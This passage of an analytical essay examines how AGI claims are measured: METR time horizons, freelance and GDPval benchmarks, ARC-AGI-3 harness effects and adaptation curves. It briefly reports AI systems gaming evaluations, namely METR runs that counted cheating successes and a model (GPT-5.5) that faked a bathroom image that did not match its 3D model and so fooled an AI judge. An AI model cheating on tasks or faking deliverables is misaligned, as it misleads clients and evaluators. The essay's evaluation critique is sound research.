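The choice of tasks and the statistical model both affect these figures. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Progress appeared to be about a fifth faster, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model that METR corrected in March. The correction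 lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less.

Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the rate since 2023. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

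In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

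### Why a forecast in hours can fail

Working time has a unit and a true zero, both of which the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one.

A forecast about time horizons is therefore easy to state precisely. If the time horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* days, it will be *h* × 2^(*n*/*d*) after *n* days. A time horizon of 16 hours must double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. That takes ten months if the doubling time is 89 days and 21 months if it is 188 days.

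Such forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Less than two months later, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative. ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes the opposite error in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two.

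The confidence intervals make it harder to say when a forecast has failed. The interval for Opus 4.6 contains Cotra's entire 20th-to-80th percentile range. Forecasters would have to agree beforehand whether the central estimate or the whole interval has to be above a threshold.

Measuring ability in units of time also does not give it a true zero, even though time has one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system with twice another's time horizon is thus not necessarily twice as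 able.

### What the hours leave out

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

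Also, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and the lengths of long tasks are more often estimated than measured. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, in the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests.

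*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, although Claude was obviously better. This overstates the problem, because the difference between the models is more certain than either estimate. Both models attempted the same tasks, so if METR had happened to choose unusually easy ones, both estimates would have been too high.

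For the same reason, the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. Doubling every task's recorded length would double every model's time horizon without changing the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. The time horizons were less stable. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the growth rate.

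The rule for counting cheating can change the result even more. METR's value for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if successes obtained by cheating count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The first rule is better for measuring ability at the intended task, but it may underestimate that ability because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. A claim that a system has reached 100 hours therefore has to state how cheating is counted, or both sides can say they were right.

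There is no agreed task length at which a system counts as AGI. If the threshold were a working year, or 2,000 hours, a system with a time horizon of 16 hours would be 0.8 per cent of the way there measured in hours, but 59 per cent of the way measured in doublings from a one-minute task. "How far off" therefore has no definite answer without an agreed end point and an agreed way to count the distance. Even a system with a one-year time horizon on software tasks might be unable to do other kinds of tasks, such as planning a wedding.

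### From benchmark tasks to real research

Companies have begun to publish results for the work that their own researchers give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

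In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. He estimates an 80 per cent time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's results give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

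Part of this gap comes from how human time is measured. METR's professionals are new to each project, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's tasks would take METR's professionals ten times as long as they take OpenAI's own staff, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The remaining gap could still be important, and the OpenAI results support Naam's broader point that well-specified tasks are a poor substitute for ordinary work.

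### Definitions based on economic value

OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition is about whether machines can do people's jobs, so it doesn't require deciding which mental abilities count. It is reasonable for someone worried about wages or unemployment. To make it falsifiable, somebody has to list the work, weight it and specify how good the results must be. Two benchmarks do some of this.

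The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid people to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 per project.

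In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare this work with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

When Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the benchmark, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results:

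| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, both give 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The difference is less than one project, which is smaller than the margin of error from chance, about five percentage points either way with 240 projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The testers ran the three newest models in a stronger harness, in which a second agent criticises each piece of work and sends it back for improvement. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

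Judging the work is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging. It adjusted an AI judge to match people's average rating of earlier models, then used it on two new ones. The AI judge gave automation rates of 17.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 18.8 per cent for Opus 4.8, more than twice the rates from human judges, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that looked nothing like its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are weak at using such software.

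The benchmark also directly tests the time horizon outside software. AI success stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional would need increased. Task length is therefore not a useful measure of difficulty for this mixture of paid work, although it is for software tasks. For example, current models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

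### GDPval and the meaning of a tie

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the economy with smaller pieces of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts then compare a model's result with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

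BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o won or tied 13.7 per cent of these comparisons and GPT-5 nearly three times as many. In later results, the best model won or tied about 74 per cent.

The 74 per cent includes tasks on which the model only tied with the professionals. If two equally good accountants tied on 20 per cent of tasks and each won half of the rest, each would win or tie on 60 per cent. Similarly, on the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer as good as the first would probably score well below 100 per cent. Testers could find the human level on either benchmark by asking a second group of professionals to do the same tasks.

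The newest comparisons use a version adapted by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It reports Elo ratings, which are calculated from models' wins and losses against each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44 per cent of their direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done worse partly because it stopped working sooner. Elo ratings can show which model is ahead, but no rating marks the level at which a model counts as AGI.

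The best published results on the two benchmarks, 74 per cent and 16 per cent, differ widely even though both compare AI with paid professionals. GDPval's tasks are smaller, while a freelance project may require several kinds of specialist software. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as scores on both benchmarks rise, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

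### Most work, by what count?

The meaning of "most" in OpenAI's definition can depend on whether we count occupations, jobs or pay. If a company has 70 clerks on $30,000 a year, 20 accountants on $60,000 and 10 lawyers on $400,000, an AI system that can do only the clerks' work has automated one occupation in three, 70 per cent of the jobs and 29 per cent of the pay. It does most of the company's work only when we count jobs.

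The Remote Labor Index counts every project equally, whatever the client paid. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects. It automated about 5 per cent of the total value if those 38 projects were worth $200 each on average, and about 40 per cent if they were worth $1,500 each. The result would be easier to interpret if the index reported the shares of projects, hours and pay that were automated.

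The list of jobs also changes over time. Two centuries ago, most people in most countries worked on farms. Tractors and other machines now do much of that work, so measured against a list of jobs from 1800, machines have automated a large share of all work. People moved into other jobs. Clark raises the same issue about AI by comparing the growth of its abilities with the growth of work in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning work they do at the lowest cost relative to the alternatives. A definition that always refers to the current economy may never be met, because work that machines have taken over stops being a human job. A definition that refers to a fixed list, such as the occupations of 2025, can be met, but it gradually becomes less relevant.

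Profit and revenue are worse measures of generality, and a poor basis for calling a system AGI, because they depend largely on things other than the system's abilities. A narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions, while a much more general system could earn less because rivals sold something similar at a low price or because the law kept it out of hospitals and courts. Revenue can also double when a company doubles its customers for the same model.

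### Whole jobs and separate tasks

*Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) identifies a central tension between wanting AI that can do any human job and scoring it on narrow, separate tasks. Tests of separate tasks are cheap and repeatable, and their results are easy to compare. But a job also involves noticing what needs doing, remembering what happened last month and deciding when to ask for help, so a system could pass a test of every task in a job description and still be unable to do the job.

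Hawkins suggests varying how much the tester tells the system. In an invented office job, the system processes documents according to a manual in which some rules conflict. With the most help, the tester names the conflicting rules and explains that some cases need more information or a manager's decision. With less help, the tester only names the rules. With the least, the tester tells the system to process its inbox according to the manual. A system that succeeds only with the most help can follow instructions, but someone else still has to find the problems, which is part of the job.

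Testing whole jobs has drawbacks too. Like a university degree, a three-month trial gives only one result, and that result depends partly on the employer. A count of fully automated jobs also gives no credit to a system that can do nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's work but never handles a disputed invoice properly. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra attributes AI agents' weaker results on long, open-ended projects partly to poor learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory. Such a weakness could prevent thousands of jobs from being fully automated, and fixing it could make the count jump.

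A better measure would be how much human work remains. Researchers could choose jobs at random from a published list, give an AI system each job for a month, and record how many hours people spend instructing it, correcting it and doing what it cannot do. If a 40-hour-a-week job still needs 12 hours of human work a week, the system has replaced 70 per cent of the human work. This measure is in hours and has a true zero, which gives an economic definition of AGI a natural end point, where most of the listed jobs need no human work. A forecaster could predict that the median job will need less than four hours of human work a week by a certain date, and anyone could check the prediction.

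## Whether a test should require off-the-shelf performance

An employer who gives an AI system a job for a month can hand over the instructions on the first morning or first pay engineers to spend half a year preparing the system. The prepared system will probably need less human help, but some of the improvement is the engineers' work. The rules of an AGI test therefore have to specify how much preparation is allowed. In September 2026, changing the amount allowed raised one model's score on one benchmark from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

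### Degrees of adaptation

People can adapt a system to a test a little or a lot. From least to most, the main possibilities are:

1. The released system with plain instructions. ARC-AGI-3 began this way, with a short prompt telling the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that it should reply with an action.
2. A general harness from the system's maker. This is software that the maker offers for all kinds of work, such as a feature that summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it.
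3. A harness written for the test. Somebody who knows what kind of tasks to expect chooses the tools, the display format or the strategy.
4. Further training on similar tasks, which changes the model itself.
5. A rebuilt system, with new components or a new program for the new kind of task.

"Off the shelf" could allow only plain instructions, or it could also allow the maker's general harness. Including the harness makes more sense for most purposes, because customers get it with the model. A workable rule would count preparation as off the shelf if the maker offered it to every user for general use and did not design it around the test.

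A rule requiring off-the-shelf performance is hard to apply to training, because a developer can train a model on thousands of imitation test items before releasing it. Testers can then run the model with plain instructions, and the test will look off-the-shelf even though the model has had as much preparation as one trained for the test after release. ARC Prize suspected that something like this had happened with its first two benchmarks.

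The boundary between adaptation and off-the-shelf performance also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of reasoning in steps. Researchers first got GPT-3 to do this by wrapping a harness around it, and a few years later OpenAI built the technique into its o1 model.

Even with plain instructions, a tester must choose how to present the task. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) points out that a harness can show a model the ARC-AGI-3 games as pictures, grids of symbols, lists of objects or a record of what changed after each move. The benchmark does not specify which. If the tester chooses a list of objects, the model does not have to identify the objects itself.

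### Whose intelligence the score measures

The main reason to require off-the-shelf performance is that a prepared system's score partly measures the intelligence of the people who prepared it. ARC Prize illustrated this with a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The program replays moves that people made, so its score reflects only their intelligence.

Most harnesses are less extreme, and it is harder to say how much of their success comes from the model. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways a developer can prepare a system too specifically for the test. In one, the developer trains or configures the system using knowledge of particular games and then tests it on those games. In the other, the developer prepares it for this type of game in general, by training it on imitations or writing suitable strategies into its harness. The second method can also raise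 scores on secret games, without making the system better at anything else.

ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over from familiar games to unfamiliar ones. The Duke example is weaker evidence for this than ARC Prize suggests, because neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from, and the harness still helped on one of them.

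Adams and colleagues stated the same idea more generally in their 2012 roadmap. Their first requirement for an AGI is that it must not need reprogramming for new tasks. Deep Blue and Watson both fail this requirement, since engineers would have had to reprogram them for other kinds of work.

Adams and colleagues adapted this rule from a list by the AI researchers Laird and Wray, who had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks. The 2012 version allows a system to change its own structure, even dramatically, as long as the system makes the changes itself rather than a programmer. It also allows education, which Adams and colleagues contrast with what Watson needed. A system could satisfy the rule by reading an insurance manual and learning to process claims, but not if an engineer had to turn the manual into code.

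Further training is harder to classify because engineers choose the examples and run the training, but do not have to write a program for the task. A reasonable criterion is whether the same preparation would teach a person the task. Manuals, worked examples and feedback would, but a ready-made program for parsing claim forms would only do part of the job for them.

An off-the-shelf rule also makes claims easier to refute, because it fixes in advance how a system may be prepared for the test. Suppose a company says that its system can do a claims handler's work, and the system fails a test. If the company may adapt the system without limit, it can always reply that better engineers would have succeeded. If the system passes, sceptics can attribute its success to the engineers.

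### Why some adaptation is fair

People need training for most jobs too. A new call-centre worker usually gets some, and a surgeon gets years of it. Refusing an AI system the two-week course that every new employee takes would hold it to a higher standard than the employees.

How much preparation a system should get depends on how much the people in the human baseline had. The people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games were members of the public seeing them for the first time, so an unprepared system is a good match for them. METR's baseline comes from professionals with about five years' experience, and it is less clearly fair to compare them with a system that has never been taught the company's methods. Even if a tester gave the professionals and the system the same instructions for the task, the test would still compare a trained person with an untrained machine.

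Safety testing provides a stronger reason to allow adaptation. People who estimate risk need a lot of elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get the best performance a system can give. Suppose a system breaks into a copy of a bank's network in 2 of 100 attempts with plain instructions, and in 40 of 100 after a skilled team has spent a month building tools for it. If criminals could also spend a month on the problem, the bank would badly underestimate its risk by relying on the first figure. Even the second figure is only a lower limit on what the system can do, because another team might get better results.

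The second figure can matter to the bank without measuring general intelligence, since a narrow hacking program could be just as dangerous. Testers can use a heavily adapted version of a system to estimate risk and a less adapted version to judge whether the system is an AGI, as long as they do not report either result as the answer to the other question.

A ban on adaptation can also hide the ability to learn, which many definitions treat as central. A system that is poor at a task on Monday but excellent by Friday would score lower on a Monday test than a system that stays mediocre all week.

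Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions into those that require AI to do tasks out of the box and those that require it to learn them. They prefer the second kind and base their alternative to AGI on it. This alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. In their view, the only obvious way to measure a definition based on doing tasks is to test the system on every task, and the list of tasks is endless.

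But a definition based on learning also needs a list of skills to test, and Goldfeder and colleagues propose no test procedure. Speed could be measured in hours, examples or money, and the choice matters because a company can reduce the hours by using more chips. The tester would also have to state how well the system must perform before it counts as having learned. A system that meets that standard immediately has an adaptation time of zero, so strong off-the-shelf performance is the limiting case of fast learning.

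Some systems now do part of the adapting themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness called VISTA. In one condition, the harness stayed fixed. In another, the agent could improve its stored memory as it went along, and in a third it could also change its skills, tools and the automatic steps that run around each action. The fixed condition controlled for the effect of having more attempts. Letting the agent make changes had clear benefits. Under the 2012 rule, these benefits count as the agent's own achievement, although people designed the harness that made them possible.

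### One model, two scores

The clearest evidence of how much the harness matters comes from OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the benchmark and reported the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The model generates private reasoning before each move, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning between moves and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue.

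With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. It argued that testers should use these settings because ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, use them too.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the semi-private games, which it reserves for testing commercial models. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

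| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

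More reasoning generally led to a much higher score with the Standard harness but made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. It was also faster and cheaper with the Provider Adapter. Some of the smaller differences, such as the better result for "none" than for "low" in the Standard column, may be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run. But chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of at least 35 points between the two harnesses at all six settings.

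ARC Prize treats the two results as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

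OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the comparison is invalid because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, and acknowledges that The Next Web's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

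The headline, however, overstates the harness's contribution. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the harness could not have produced 99.9 per cent without a much better model.

The higher score is arguably the better match for the human baseline. A person playing one of these games remembers between moves what they were trying to do. The Standard harness is more like asking someone to play with only a notepad to remind them of their earlier thinking. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, and OpenAI already used them in its products, so the higher score still counts as off-the-shelf performance if that term includes the maker's general harness.

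ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. Testers can't see the retained reasoning, and a maker could put anything behind its own interface, including tools suited to a particular test. A common harness at least gives every model the same visible help. Neither harness measures how much Astra had practised. OpenAI's staff had studied Sol's attempts at the games by July, and no one can tell from the scores whether Astra's training data included similar games.

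ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go, and checked its predictions against the game. Adams and colleagues would presumably accept this, since Astra did the programming. But the comparison with the people in the baseline is still unfair, because they had no computer to program.

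### A trained entry in 2024

In an earlier case, OpenAI prepared a preview version of o3 by training it on three-quarters of the public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, it scored 75.7 per cent on the benchmark's semi-private tasks, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

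OpenAI did not train o3 on the secret tasks, and the public tasks were meant for developers to use. OpenAI staff also described the public tasks as a tiny part of o3's training data. But the result was not off-the-shelf performance, because the model had practised on examples of the same kind of puzzle.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had not had this direct training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 per cent on low reasoning effort and 53 per cent on medium. The whole drop can't be attributed to the missing training, because the released o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available. It had probably also seen some of the public tasks indirectly. To isolate the effect of the direct training, OpenAI would have had to train two otherwise identical copies, one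 with the ARC tasks and one without, and run them with the same computing power.

ARC Prize has since taken three different positions on this question. In December 2024, it gave the trained o3 first place on its public leaderboard. In March 2026, it announced that its official ARC-AGI-3 scores would exclude systems specially prepared for the test and would not use a harness. By September, it was publishing scores from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness. Each position is defensible, but anyone comparing results across these dates needs to know which one applied to each result.

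### Workarounds and whole systems

The dispute over tools is sharpest over memory. *A Definition of AGI* excludes search and outside memory from its memory scores because it regards them as capability contortions, workarounds like using a very long conversation in place of lasting memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider such long conversations inefficient and expensive.

They think web search hides two weaknesses: the system cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experiences that it can update. A user who sees only the correct answers may think the system has a much better memory than it does.

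This warning is sensible, but the line between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw consistently. GPT-5, for example, took the test in a mode that let it reason in writing before answering, which uses a model's strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. Cost is not a good criterion either, because training a model is also very expensive and nobody deducts points for that.

The proposed remedy makes the line look even less clear. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, so they would accept some additions to the model but not a searchable notebook. If a system with a notebook can repeat a phone number after two days and follow a user's preferences without a reminder, the objection is to how it remembers rather than to what it can do. A definition that requires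 the abilities of an educated adult should not depend on how a system remembers. Some future AGI might also consist of several separate parts, none of which is impressive alone.

Switching off the tools still helps diagnose what is wrong. A doctor may ask a patient to walk without a stick to see how badly the leg is injured, even though the patient will use the stick at home. The best solution is to report the score with and without tools. If GPT-5 had earned full marks for memory storage by using notes, its total would have been 67 with them and 57 without, and readers could have used whichever figure suited their purpose. Giving systems with and without a built-in memory the same month of work would also test the prediction that workarounds fail on long tasks.

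Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become increasingly impractical, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They add that the human brain also has different systems for different functions, so having parts is no reason to disqualify a machine.

Their approach still requires judgement. If a test of historical knowledge allows web search, it measures how well the system searches. Burnell and colleagues want testers to consider this for each test separately, and at the very least to give people the same tools as the AI system. That would make the comparison fair, but it can also defeat the test's purpose. Almost everyone with a search engine can find the date of a battle, so a history quiz would no longer show who knows history.

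Giving a person and a model the same tools does not guarantee equal conditions. People bring their own memory to a test, while a model may have comparable memory only if the harness provides it. A rule that gives both the same notepad could therefore favour the person, which is much the same problem as with the Standard harness.

### Performance as a curve

Testers could measure performance after several amounts of preparation, rather than just one, and publish the results as a curve. The curve would begin at off-the-shelf performance. An employer could look at the point that matches its training budget, and a security agency at the point that a well-funded attacker could reach.

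Suppose two systems learn to process insurance claims from worked examples, without anyone writing code for them. System A starts at 60 per cent correct and can reach at most 80. System B starts at 30 and can reach at most 95. Each closes half the gap to its maximum with every 100 examples, so after *n* examples their scores are:

A = 80 − 20 × 2^(−*n*/100)

B = 95 − 65 × 2^(−*n*/100)

The table also includes invented scores for human trainees who study the same examples.

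| Worked examples | System A | System B | Median trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 70% | 63% | 55% |
| 200 | 75% | 79% | 72% |
| 400 | 79% | 91% | 85% |

A would score far higher than B on an off-the-shelf test. B catches up after about 158 examples, when both score 73 per cent, and leads from then on. An insurer that can supply only 50 examples should choose A, while one with a large archive should choose B.

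The curve also shows that a system's speed of learning depends on the standard of performance used to measure it. A takes 100 examples to reach 70 per cent and B takes about 138, so A appears to learn faster. But to reach 75 per cent, A takes 200 examples and B about 170. B reaches 85 per cent after about 270 examples, and A never does. Goldfeder and colleagues would have to name a standard of performance before their measure could rank the two systems.

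Averaging the whole curve does not solve this, because the result depends on where the curve stops. Over the first 100 examples, A averages 66 per cent and B averages 48. Over the first 800, A averages 76 and B averages 83.

A claim about AGI could instead be that a system will do at least as well as the median trainee at all four points. System A fails because it falls behind after 400 examples. System B passes, even though an off-the-shelf test would have ranked it well below A. To test generality, the testers would repeat this with many kinds of work, chosen after the developers had finished the system.

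Preparation includes at least data, engineering time and money, and it is important to report them separately. If B could learn from the examples only after engineers had spent 300 hours writing software to help it, its score with no engineering time would stay at 30 per cent however many examples it received. In the graded measure, the no-reprogramming rule selects the curve on which engineering time is zero. The other curves are still useful to a company that has engineers.

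Money spent on preparation also differs from money spent on each answer, because a company that trains a system once can use the result many times. The two results for the o3 preview show only spending on answers. At the prices ARC Prize later adopted, 100 tasks cost $2,680 at the lower setting and $456,000 at the higher one, and the score rose by 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in computing power. A customer would have to pay the higher price again for the next 100 tasks.

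ARC Prize already separates some kinds of adaptation. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* identifies the harness and has a separate category for systems that competitors built for ARC Prize contests. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts other systems that are general-purpose and reproducible, though ARC Prize does not independently check most of their scores. These labels show what kind of preparation a system had, but a curve would also show how much it had and how much each further hour or dollar improved its score.

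Measuring how a system's performance changes with the amount of adaptation it receives would be expensive. Testers need new tasks at each level of adaptation, because a system may remember tasks it has already tried. The result also depends on who adapts the system, so several teams should work from the same starting point, and testers should publish the range of results as well as the best one. Training before release is the most difficult problem, because a system already trained on 10,000 insurance claims will seem to need no examples to process new ones. Developers would have to disclose such training, or testers would have to invent kinds of work that no system could have been trained on.

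Spending limits must also be enforced. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. The extra spending probably did not cause the difference between the harnesses, because the more expensive runs had the lower scores. But a test that compares systems at a stated budget is unfair if one system can spend several times as much as the others.
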